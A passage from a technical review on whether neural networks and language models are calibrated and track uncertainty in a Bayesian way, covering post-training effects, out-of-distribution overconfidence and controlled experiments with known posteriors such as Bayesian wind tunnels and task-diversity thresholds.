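Early results for language models were mixed. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) reported that BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated in tasks such as recognising paraphrases, when the test data resembled their training data. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated when answering questions.

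Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights on multiple-choice questions. They labelled the options with letters, so that each answer was a single token, and recorded the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included example questions.

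Replacing one option with "none of the above" made the models significantly less accurate and less well calibrated. A model with a stable distribution over possible answers should handle this change, since the probability of "none of the above" is one minus the total probability of the other options. The models' calibration on ordinary questions may therefore depend a good deal on their familiarity with that kind of test.

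An open question is harder to score, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. For *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Nearly all the base models, which had only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

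The base models were calibrated at different levels of confidence, which is better evidence of tracking than a low ECE alone would be. They must have separated questions they would probably get right from ones they would probably get wrong, which they couldn't have done by always stating the same base rate. However, they might have done it by recognising which kinds of question are hard, without weighing evidence about the particular answer.

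Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by extending the theory of Błasiok and colleagues. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on certain questions but right on only 60 percent of them. It could lower its loss by giving less probability to every phrasing of its most probable answer. But because it writes one token at a time, it would have to start making that adjustment at the first token, before it has produced an answer. They therefore expect a model to be calibrated when it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. To test this, they trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 models to predict that distribution on school mathematics problems. The models whose add-ons predicted it well were also better calibrated.

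The theory gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step, because the model usually can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. Their confidence in an answer is the share of sampled solutions that reach it. When 60 percent of the solutions reached one answer and the rest were scattered among others, that answer was almost always right.

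### After post-training

Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it. One common step trains it towards responses that people prefer, which adjusts its probabilities to earn reward rather than to predict text. Suppose answer A is right on 60 percent of similar questions and answer B on the other 40 percent. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If the model is instead rewarded for each correct answer, its average reward is highest when it always answers A. It then gives A a probability of 1 but is right only 60 percent of the time.

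OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 lost calibration in post-training. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar loss in their own preference-trained models, though adjusting the temperature largely corrected it. The loss varied between models. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for GPT-3.5 at similar confidence.

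Results from 2025 help identify which kind of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a Mistral base model with two post-trained versions of it. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, still with cross-entropy, were fairly well calibrated. The version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, was significantly miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that DPO had the worst calibration of the methods it compares.

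The errors can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 21.2 percent for GPT-4o and 25.2 percent for a Llama 3.1 model after fine-tuning and DPO. Using a pretrained model as a guide to the right level of confidence reduced the errors to 7.0 and 5.4 percent.

There is also contrary evidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 and found that the post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size, under all three methods of estimating uncertainty. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues allows good calibration after post-training, but it is harder to reconcile with base models that do worse. The two studies may measure different kinds of confidence, and "post-training" covers procedures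 with quite different objectives. None of these comparisons includes a model released in 2026. Current models that combine reinforcement learning with long reasoning fall outside the conditions under which the theory predicts calibration.

When a model states its confidence in words, as in "I'm 90 percent sure", the 90 is part of the text. Cross-entropy training rewards an accurate probability for the token "90", given what people tend to write in that position. It doesn't directly reward a match between the number 90 and how often the model is right. A model could therefore have excellent token probabilities and still state confidence levels that poorly match its rate of success. In late 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues considered it still unclear from earlier experiments whether models were naturally calibrated in this sense.

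### Inputs far from the training data

All the results so far come from inputs at least broadly like the training data. A softmax must divide all its probability among the known classes, so a digit classifier can't reject a picture of a shoe, but it could give each digit a probability of 0.1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that standard ReLU networks tend instead to give one class a high probability when an input is far from the training data.

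A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number t, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the difference between two class scores grows linearly with t. Hein and colleagues show that for almost every starting input the confidence approaches 1, unless two classes share exactly the same linear part. For example, if there are two classes and their scores differ by 0.5t, the confidence is 0.62 at t = 1, 0.993 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 20. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, since a temperature of 2 only doubles the t at which a given confidence occurs.

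The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values have a limited range. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks avoid the behaviour. Their features fade to zero with distance from stored points, so these networks give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

Exact inference can behave the same way, so this behaviour does not show that ReLU networks are not Bayesian. For the two bell curves in the EM example, centred at 0 and 4, the log-odds that a point x came from the second are 4x − 8. Because the calculation allows only these two sources, the correct posterior probability of the second is almost 1 at x = 100, even though neither curve plausibly produced the point.

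Two additions to the calculation would lower its confidence far from the training data. The first is a hypothesis for inputs that belong to no known class. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds such a class and proves that, in ReLU networks, it comes to dominate the original classes as inputs move away from the training data. The second is uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the slope in the earlier example had a Gaussian posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, instead of a fixed value of 0.5. Averaging over that posterior would keep the confidence below 0.84 at any distance, because 0.84 is the probability that the slope is positive. Ordinary training supplies neither addition. Hein and colleagues lowered confidence on unfamiliar images by adding noise images to the training set and penalising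 confident answers on them.

Calibration suffers less when the test data differ only mildly from the training data. Minderer and colleagues tested models on ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and compression. Calibration generally got worse as the corruption increased, but more slowly for the Vision Transformer than for most other model families. Larger models also stayed better calibrated than smaller ones.

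### Confidence that moves with the evidence

A more direct test of whether a model tracks uncertainty is to keep the question fixed and change the evidence. Kadavath and colleagues came closest to this with P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They added an extra output to a language model and trained that output to predict, from the question alone, how often the model's sampled answers would be right.

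They then expanded the prompt with information that had never appeared in this training. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source document for a trivia question or a useful hint for a mathematics problem. It also responded appropriately to misleading hints. If P(IK) were only a fixed difficulty score for each question, it would not have changed, so these results support tracking.

P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anybody. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two equally capable models trained on different data. Each model predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

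P(IK) needed explicit training on right and wrong answers, so it doesn't come from predicting text alone. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model without such training by showing it one of its own answers and asking whether the answer was true. With worked examples in the prompt, the probability the model assigned to "true" was well calibrated, and showing it several of its other attempts improved its judgements.

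These changes are in the right direction, but their size has not been shown to be right. After training on trivia, P(IK) could still separate arithmetic and programming problems the model would solve from those it wouldn't, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Under Bayes' rule, how far a hint should move the estimate depends on how reliable such hints are. For real trivia questions and word problems, nobody has a correct figure to compare the model's change with.

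## Controlled experiments: tasks with a known posterior

In an artificial task, the experimenter writes the process that generates the data, and so can calculate the exact posterior predictive at every step. The network trains on outcomes alone. The experimenter then compares its predictions with the exact ones on sequences that were not in the training data.

How much a match with the known posterior proves depends on the task. A short rule may give the same answers as Bayes' rule, and the test data may differ from the training data only in their random draws.

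### Noisy cues

In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained small networks on nine tasks from perception research. In one task, two groups of simulated neurons respond to the same object, as when a person both sees and feels it. Each neuron has a preferred position and fires more spikes the closer the object is to that position, with random variation from trial to trial. When a group's gain is high, all its neurons fire more, and the group indicates the object's position more reliably. The gains change between trials, and the network is not given their values.

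The network had a single hidden layer of 200 ReLU units. Its only feedback was the object's true position, and training minimised the squared error. The best possible answer under that loss is the mean of the posterior, which for a flat prior is roughly

estimate = Σ (spikes × preferred position) / Σ spikes

where the sums run over the neurons in both groups. Suppose the first group fires 20 spikes whose preferred positions average 10, and the second fires 5 that average 14. The formula gives 10.8, while weighting the two cues equally gives 12. Orhan and Ma also ran reference models that ignored reliability in this way, and the trained networks came much closer to the optimum.

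For a harder test, they trained a network on only two settings, both gains at 5 or both at 25, where weighting the cues equally works reasonably well. They then tested it on every pairing of gains from 5 to 25 in steps of five, so one cue could be five times as strong as the other. After as few as 50 training examples, the network's error was 10.9 percent above the optimum, and it shifted its weight towards the stronger cue as the ratio of the gains changed.

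The formula suggests that a network could do this by pooling all the spikes, which automatically gives more weight to the more active group without a separate estimate of reliability. Orhan and Ma themselves explain the success by noting that scaling both groups' activity by the same factor leaves the right answer unchanged, and that the architecture happens to favour suitable behaviour outside the training range.

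The task requires only a position as output, so the network could have discarded its uncertainty. To test whether it had, Orhan and Ma froze a trained hidden layer and connected it to a new network that also received a third cue. Weighting the third cue properly requires information about how reliable the first two were together. The combined network performed close to optimally, so the frozen layer must have kept most of that information.

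Another task required a recurrent network to follow a signal that drifted over time. The optimal procedure, a Kalman filter, carries an estimate and its uncertainty from each moment to the next and uses both to weigh new evidence. The network also came close to the optimum on this task, and it generalised to intermediate gains after training on only the lowest and highest.

Orhan and Ma are cautious about how far their result generalizes. They attribute the fast learning to the tasks themselves, whose solutions are smooth and depend on few dimensions. They also note that the network would need retraining from scratch if the number of distractors in a visual search changed.

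Later researchers applied the same design to sequences. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik and colleagues) compared trained agents with ideal ones on prediction and gambling tasks. Müller and colleagues turned the design into a practical tool in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). Their prior-data fitted networks train on artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior, then take a dataset as input and output predictions directly. Dalal, Misra and Parekh note in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) that research on such networks mostly measures the accuracy of the predictions rather than how closely they match the exact posterior.

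### Eliminating possibilities

Agarwal and colleagues measured that match in four tasks, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". In the first, each sequence has a new random bijection, a one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The network reads some of the input–output pairs and predicts the output for the next input. After k different pairs, the 20 − k unused outputs are equally likely, so the correct entropy is log₂(20 − k). It falls from 4.32 bits at the start to 1 bit when two outputs remain.

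Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers and 2.67 million weights for 150,000 steps, then tested it on 2,000 new bijections. The entropy of its predictions differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average, or by 0.007 in their later comparison of architectures. For inputs that had not yet appeared, the KL divergence was 0.0008 nats, so the predictions themselves agreed, not only their entropies. The 0.003-bit error is small, but it can't be smaller than single-precision rounding noise, as they describe it, because single precision keeps about seven digits.

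There are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ bijections of 20 symbols, so the network can't have memorised them. Short contexts do recur, because two pairs can appear in only 144,400 ways and training used 9.6 million sequences. Three pairs can appear in 47 million ways, and memorising quickly becomes implausible as more pairs are added.

The more serious difficulty is that a model can give the exact posterior predictive at every step by spreading the probability evenly over the outputs that have not appeared yet. This requires only a list of used outputs and a division, not a representation of bijections. Some test sequences repeated an earlier input, although the task description rules this out, and in those cases the model must also copy the earlier output.

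Each input-output pair in this task rules out some bijections, and the rest all fit the data equally well, so the network never has to weigh a better explanation against a worse one. The prior never changes either. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training produced correct predictions, including for new bijections, but not whether the network weighs hypotheses or keeps track of which outputs have been used.

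### Following a hidden state

In a hidden Markov model, evidence about the hidden state arrives gradually. For example, a machine with two states, A and B, might stay in its current state 90 percent of the time. It shows a red light with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and both states are equally likely at the start. A red light raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.73. The machine may then switch states before the next light, which lowers the probability to 0.68, and a second red light raises it to 0.85. The forward algorithm alternates these two updates to compute the exact posterior over the hidden state.

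The second task of Agarwal and colleagues uses models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence comes from a new model with random transition and symbol probabilities, which are listed in a header at the start of the sequence. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible models, which is too many to memorise. But the network can read the model's probabilities from the header, so the only latent variable is the current state.

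This supports only the narrower conclusion that the network can calculate with given numbers, not that it can infer an unknown process. The calculation is still much more demanding than the bijection rule. The network has to multiply, add and rescale unfamiliar probabilities, and no simple count of past symbols gives the answer, so a network that succeeds is doing more than fitting patterns.

Agarwal and colleagues are also unclear about what the network was trained to predict. They describe the target in one place as the next symbol and in another as the current hidden state. If it was the hidden state, the network learned to infer hidden states because it was given them as labels. Only next-symbol training, in which the network sees nothing but symbols, resembles the training of a language model.

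Agarwal and colleagues report an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. The average rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.0288 bits at 50. They say the error grows smoothly, with no break at the twentieth symbol, and take this as strong evidence that the network learned a procedure it can repeat indefinitely.

Their averages imply a steep rise, however. If the network reads from left to right, as language models do, later symbols can't affect its earlier predictions, so the first 20 errors should be the same in a longer sequence. For the average over 30 symbols to reach 0.0125 bits, the errors at positions 21 to 30 must then average about 0.037 bits, roughly 500 times the average over the first 20. That is still small compared with the 0.4-bit error of a network that failed the task. The procedure seems to keep working approximately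 beyond its training length, but much less precisely.

Close agreement at the training length doesn't establish that a network has learned the forward algorithm, which is why the longer sequences matter. Agarwal and colleagues trained a variant network with attention switched off in the top two layers. At 20 symbols, the training length, its error was 0.0016 bits, which would pass for near-perfect inference in most experiments. The error rose to 0.56 bits at 30 symbols and 1.79 at 50, out of a possible 2.32.

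The relabelling test is less informative. Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the arbitrary names of the hidden states in the header, recomputed the posterior and found the network's error unchanged. But the random process that generates the models treats all five states alike, so a shuffled model is exactly as probable under the training distribution as the original. A network that does well on new models should therefore also do well, on average, on shuffled ones. The test could reveal a bias towards certain labels, but it doesn't show how the network performs outside its training distribution.

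### Two errors for the same task

The current version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues gives two figures for the transformer's error on the hidden-Markov task. The one in their comparison of architectures, 0.049 bits, is about 650 times the other. They explain that the comparison used a smaller model, but they list that model at 2.7 million weights and the one with the better result at 2.68 million, so the explanation can't be right as written.

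The listed design has nine layers, which at the stated width would hold about 7.1 million weights by the usual count, so the more accurate transformer may have been the larger one. If so, Agarwal and colleagues compared it with a much smaller network without attention, which had 2.70 million weights, although they describe the two as matched in capacity.

Their check on the full distributions also has a problem. For the hidden-Markov task, they report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and by Pinsker's inequality it can't exceed the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.0074 here. Either at least one of the figures is wrong, or they come from different predictions.

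The broad result stands despite these discrepancies. An error of 0.049 bits is about an eighth of the failing networks' error, so even by the less favourable figure the transformer follows the posterior fairly closely. But the description "exact" depends on the smaller figure. Chance is unlikely to explain the 650-fold difference, because Agarwal and colleagues report that error curves from five random seeds nearly overlap. Until the difference is resolved, the evidence supports only a good approximation.

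### Other tasks and other architectures

The third task, regression, has a continuous latent variable and most resembles textbook Bayesian statistics. The network is given six examples of a noisy linear relation with three unknown coefficients and predicts the output for a new input. With a Gaussian prior on the coefficients, the correct prediction is a Gaussian with a known mean and width. Agarwal and colleagues divided the outputs into 41 bins and trained a four-layer transformer with 857,000 weights. The match was fairly close but not exact, with a KL divergence from the correct prediction of 0.034 nats, about 40 times the figure for bijections.

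The fourth task is associative recall. The network reads 16 pairs of symbols, each a cue and a target, and must then give the target for a cue that appears again. The answer is certain once the pair has appeared, so success is evidence of memory rather than probabilistic inference. Recall may still be a component of inference on other tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues use three of the tasks to compare four architectures. Mamba and the LSTM both update a fixed-size memory as they read a sequence, and in Mamba the input has more control over how the memory changes. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain stack of layers without attention or memory.

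| | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden-Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

They use this to derive a theory of three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, carrying beliefs forward while the hidden state changes, and retrieving stored items by content. In their account, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, LSTMs have only the first, and MLPs have none.

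Whether the transformer or Mamba is more accurate depends on the transformer's error, which is unresolved. If the error is 0.049 bits, the transformer is about half as accurate as Mamba, but if it is 0.000075 bits, the transformer is about 300 times more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues offer an explanation for why Mamba is better at carrying beliefs forward, but Mamba may not be better if the smaller figure is correct.

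The LSTM had 4.77 million weights, so its failure in this experiment wasn't due to size. But the failure doesn't show that recurrent networks in general can't carry beliefs through changing states, because the much simpler ones of Orhan and Ma learned to approximate a Kalman filter, which does exactly that. Their signal always drifted in the same way, so the network could store the dynamics in its weights. Here, each sequence has new transition probabilities, and the LSTM may have failed because it had to apply dynamics that came from the input. Better tuning might also change the result, and Agarwal and colleagues limit some of their statements to their own training procedure.

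The paper describes the MLP's input inconsistently. According to the description of the architectures, the MLP receives the entire preceding sequence at every step, but according to the discussion of recall, it processes each position independently. If it received the whole sequence, its failure shows that attention or some form of memory helps training find the Bayesian answer. If it received only one symbol at a time, no network could have succeeded with that input, so the comparison doesn't show whether attention or memory helps.

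On the bijection task, the MLP's average error over 19 predictions is 1.85 bits, exactly that of a network that ignores the context and always gives each of the 20 outputs a probability of 1/20. This calculation assumes that inputs can repeat at random. So the MLP made no use of the context on that task, whether or not it had access to it. It must have had access on regression, because its divergence of 0.22 nats is several times lower than a network could achieve without the six examples. Regression is therefore the fairest of the comparisons, and the transformer's advantage there is a factor of six, compared with the factor of thousands that Agarwal and colleagues report for the hidden-Markov task.

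### Choosing between kinds of rule

The short rule for bijections fails under a different prior. Dalal and colleagues use the numbers 0 to 15 and flip a fair coin before each sequence. On heads, the sequence follows a rotation, which adds the same number c to every input and wraps around from 15 to 0. On tails, it follows a random bijection. There are 16 rotations and about 2 × 10¹³ bijections.

Suppose the first pair is 3 → 8. Both kinds of rule give it a probability of 1/16, so it favours neither, but if the rule is a rotation, it must add 5. Suppose the second pair is 10 → 15, which also adds 5. The rotation that adds 5 gives this output with certainty, and a random bijection gives it with probability 1/15. The two kinds of rule began equally likely, so the odds are now 15 to 1 in favour of a rotation, which is a posterior probability of 15/16, or 0.938. A third pair that also adds 5 raises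 the odds to 210 to 1 and the probability to 0.995.

After the two pairs above, the correct probability that 6 leads to 11 is 0.942, of which 0.938 comes from the rotation and the rest from the bijections. Spreading the probability evenly over the 14 unused outputs would give 0.071. To match the posterior, a network must distinguish the simple explanation from the complicated one and weight each correctly.

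Dalal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.8 million weights on these sequences. For about 80,000 steps it only ruled out outputs that had already appeared, then quite suddenly began to recognise rotations. Its final entropy error was 0.12 bits, and the probability of a rotation implied by its predictions was off by 0.04 on average. Transformers with 25 million and 152 million weights had entropy errors of 0.008 and 0.005 bits. When a sequence followed a rotation for several pairs and then broke the pattern, the network stopped predicting the rotation in a single step, as Bayes' rule requires.

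This is better evidence of inference than the original bijection task, because the correct answer depends on comparing explanations. However, Dalal and colleagues always tested with even prior odds between the two kinds of rule, and they leave more extreme priors for future work.

They also tried a structure that needs no arithmetic. In a fixed-point-free involution, the symbols form pairs that swap with each other, so if 3 leads to 8, then 8 leads back to 3. Seeing two input-output pairs made up of new symbols raises the posterior probability that the sequence follows such a rule only from 0.5 to 0.55. But if the next input is an earlier output, and it leads back to the earlier input, the probability rises to 0.95. The trained network's entropy error was 0.011 bits.

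In a further experiment with 12 symbols, each rule consisted of either swapped pairs or three-symbol cycles, in which a leads to b, b to c, and c back to a. No rule belongs to both kinds, so the network couldn't succeed by preferring the special case of a larger class. The entropy error was 0.077 bits, and the implied probability of each kind was off by about 0.001. The small probability error is less impressive than it looks, because a single test of whether b leads back to a identifies the kind of rule, and the correct probability is then always 0 or 1.

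All the involution sequences followed a regular schedule, with a returning symbol after every two new ones. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out a strategy that depends on position would require a random schedule.

### Rules that training did not find

A Bayesian's conclusions don't depend on what the symbols are called. Dalal and colleagues tested whether a network's conclusions share this property by giving the 16 numbers new arbitrary names in every sequence. For rotations, a header listed the names in numerical order, so the network still had all the information it needed.

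| Rule to recognise | Error with stable names (bits) | Error with new names in each sequence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant, modulo 16 | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplying by a constant, modulo 17 | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Swapped pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Swapped pairs or three-symbol cycles | 0.077 | 0.076 |

The new names made no difference with swapped pairs, because the network only has to notice that a symbol has come up before. With arithmetic, it failed almost completely. Its average error on the addition task was 1.28 bits. A predictor that ignores rotations and spreads its probability evenly over the unused outputs would average about 1.27 bits, so the network had evidently learned only the short rule from the bijection experiment.

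Dalal and colleagues increased the network from 2.8 million to 316 million weights, but the error only fell to 1.17 bits. A 25-million-weight network trained for 500,000 steps stopped improving after the first 10,000. Its error did not change when the header was replaced with a wrong one or deleted, so the network was not using the header.

A transformer can learn to read a header that assigns numbers to names. One trained only to translate names into numbers reached 100 percent accuracy within 1,500 steps. Another had to translate a name into a number, add a constant and translate the result back into a name. It was right only 18.6 percent of the time after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. The difficulty seems to lie in combining the translation with the arithmetic.

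A control experiment supports this. When the names were arbitrary but stayed the same in every sequence, the error was 0.009 bits, lower than the 0.12 bits with the numbers themselves. A transformer normally begins with a random vector for each symbol, so "3" has no numerical meaning for it at first, and a fixed renaming leaves the problem unchanged. The difference between the two errors probably comes from variation between training runs, so small differences of this kind shouldn't be given much weight.

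Even with stable names, networks did not always learn the task. Dalal and colleagues tried linear rules of the form ax + b, modulo 17, which differ from rotations only in having a multiplier. Two pairs fix the rule, so the third is the first to provide evidence, after which the odds are again 15 to 1. The network's error was 1.11 bits, close to what elimination alone would give, and a network with nine times as many weights did no better. Quadratic and higher-degree rules failed as well. Dalal and colleagues did not try longer training on the linear rules, or the gradual shift in the mix of examples that had made rotations about five times faster to learn, so it is unclear whether the linear rules are unlearnable or just slow to learn.

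These failures show a limit of the argument from the loss. The posterior predictive minimises expected cross-entropy on every one of these tasks, regardless of the names used or how complicated the arithmetic is. A network that recognised the linear rules would have had a much lower loss than one that only ruled out outputs already used, but gradient descent still settled on the latter. Whether training reaches the Bayesian answer therefore depends on how hard the necessary computation is for a transformer to learn, and the point at which it becomes too hard cannot be predicted from the loss.

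## Controlled experiments: which prior a network has learned

In nearly all the experiments so far, each training sequence had a new latent variable, such as a new bijection or a new hidden Markov model. An experimenter could instead draw a limited number of coins from the bag once and reuse them throughout training. A network could then treat those coins as the only ones that exist, or as samples from a wider family.

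These options correspond to two priors. The memorising prior puts all its probability on the finite set of training tasks, where a task is one value of the latent variable. The generalising prior is the wider distribution the experimenter drew those tasks from.

Suppose the bag contains every bias equally often, but the experimenter draws only two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. The priors then give these probabilities for heads on the next toss:

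| Tosses so far | Memorising prior | Generalising prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

After one toss, the predictions hardly differ. Eight heads in ten tosses is typical of the second training coin, and the memorising prior gives the better prediction in that case. Sixty heads in a hundred suggests a new coin with a bias near 0.6, but the memorising prior includes no such coin, so its prediction stays at 0.8. The memorising prior still gives the lowest possible expected loss in training, because only the two coins appear there.

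### Regression with a limited set of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which of the two priors transformers follow. Each task was a list of eight coefficients, w. A sequence contained up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers x and an output y = w·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.25. The network predicted each output from its inputs and the earlier examples. Before training, the researchers drew M lists of coefficients from a Gaussian. Every training sequence used one of these lists, with new inputs and noise.

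Training minimised squared error, so the best prediction uses the posterior mean of w. Under the memorising prior, this is a weighted average of the training tasks:

ŵ = Σᵢ rᵢ wᵢ, with rᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The weights rᵢ are responsibilities, with the training tasks as the components. Under the generalising prior, the posterior mean is ridge regression, a least-squares fit that shrinks the coefficients towards zero:

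ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks do not appear in the formula.

The main transformer had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, it closely matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, its performance moved gradually towards that of ridge regression.

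Raventós and colleagues looked for the point where the behaviour changed by training for longer without adding tasks. Longer training made the predictions on training tasks less like ridge regression when there were up to 16,384 tasks, but more like it when there were 32,768 or more. The task-diversity threshold for this network therefore lies between those two numbers.

Even with 32,768 tasks, each one appeared about 3,900 times in training. The memorising predictor still had the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues call the transformer "non-Bayesian" because it matched ridge regression instead of reaching the optimum of its training objective, which is also why it did well on new tasks.

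Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised the tasks imprecisely. They replaced each training task in the memorising prior with a small Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that gave the best results on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. They also trained a smaller network, whose threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for four times as long, and the threshold did not change.

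The number of tasks needed was also surprisingly small. It only doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the number needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. The result also held outside the Gaussian family. With enough tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the network learned the best predictor for that distribution. It must have learned something about the distribution's shape from the finite sample of tasks.

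Stronger weight decay lowered the number of tasks at which behaviour changes, and making the smaller network wider or deeper raised it. This threshold therefore depends partly on the network and its training.

### Transient generalisation

A single network can match first one prior and then the other during training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on a similar regression problem and followed their predictions throughout training. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising predictor, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. These task counts are far below 16,384, but the networks, the noise and the method of locating the threshold differ from those of Raventós and colleagues.

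With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialised in its training tasks, a pattern called transient generalisation. Tests would have suggested the generalising prior halfway through training but the memorising prior at the end.

Carroll and colleagues explain the switch using the theory of weight posteriors. Suppose two regions of weight space implement the two predictors. After n training examples, the log of the posterior odds in favour of the generalising region is approximately

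n × (ℓ_mem − ℓ_gen) + (λ_mem − λ_gen) × log n

where ℓ is the average loss and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that works like an effective number of parameters. The memorising region has the lower loss, so the first term is negative. If it is also more complex, the second term is positive and dominates early on, but log n grows much more slowly than n.

For example, if the difference in loss is 0.001 per example and the difference in complexity is 50, the odds turn in favour of memorising after about 670,000 examples. If the difference in loss is only 0.0001, they turn after about 7.9 million. Adding training tasks delays the switch because it makes memorising more complex and narrows the difference in loss, as the memorising prior comes to resemble the generalising one.

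Carroll and colleagues measured the complexity of the finished networks. In the networks that memorised, complexity rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression around the point where transient generalisation began, as their explanation requires. Unexpectedly, it stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks.

The formula also predicts that any network trained on a finite number of tasks will eventually memorise them, but networks above the threshold kept behaving like ridge regression throughout training. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may be due to limited capacity, too little training or a loss of the ability to change. They also say that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian selection here, and they claim only a qualitative resemblance between the two.

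### Competing strategies on Markov chains

A network's behaviour may involve more than a choice between two priors. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

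Park and colleagues found four strategies, which differ in two respects. A network can use unigram statistics (how often each state has occurred) or bigram statistics (how often each state has followed each other state). With either kind, it can retrieve, by weighting the training chains according to how well they fit the sequence, or infer, by estimating the next state's probabilities from the sequence alone.

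With enough training, the error on new chains dropped abruptly when the number of training chains reached about 64. In a run with 128 chains, the error on both familiar and new chains fell after about 600 steps. It then rose again on the new chains only, because bigram retrieval was slowly replacing bigram inference.

Park and colleagues modelled each network's predictions as a weighted average of the four strategies and fitted the weights on familiar chains. The fit was nearly perfect, and the same weights predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall during training. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before bigram inference appeared, presumably because it had more capacity to memorise.

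Park and colleagues describe retrieval and inference as Bayesian under different priors, which is right for the bigram versions. The unigram versions do not use the order of the states, which is evidence about the transition probabilities, so they do not give the exact posterior predictive under either prior. A network that relies on them early in training uses only part of the evidence, and changing the prior would not correct that.

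### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a formula that predicts a network's outputs without access to its weights. They trained transformers on three kinds of task: regression, classification, and drawing coloured balls from urns with unknown proportions. Their formula treats a network's prediction as an average of the memorising and generalising predictions, with a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−η)) on the memorising one, where

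η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

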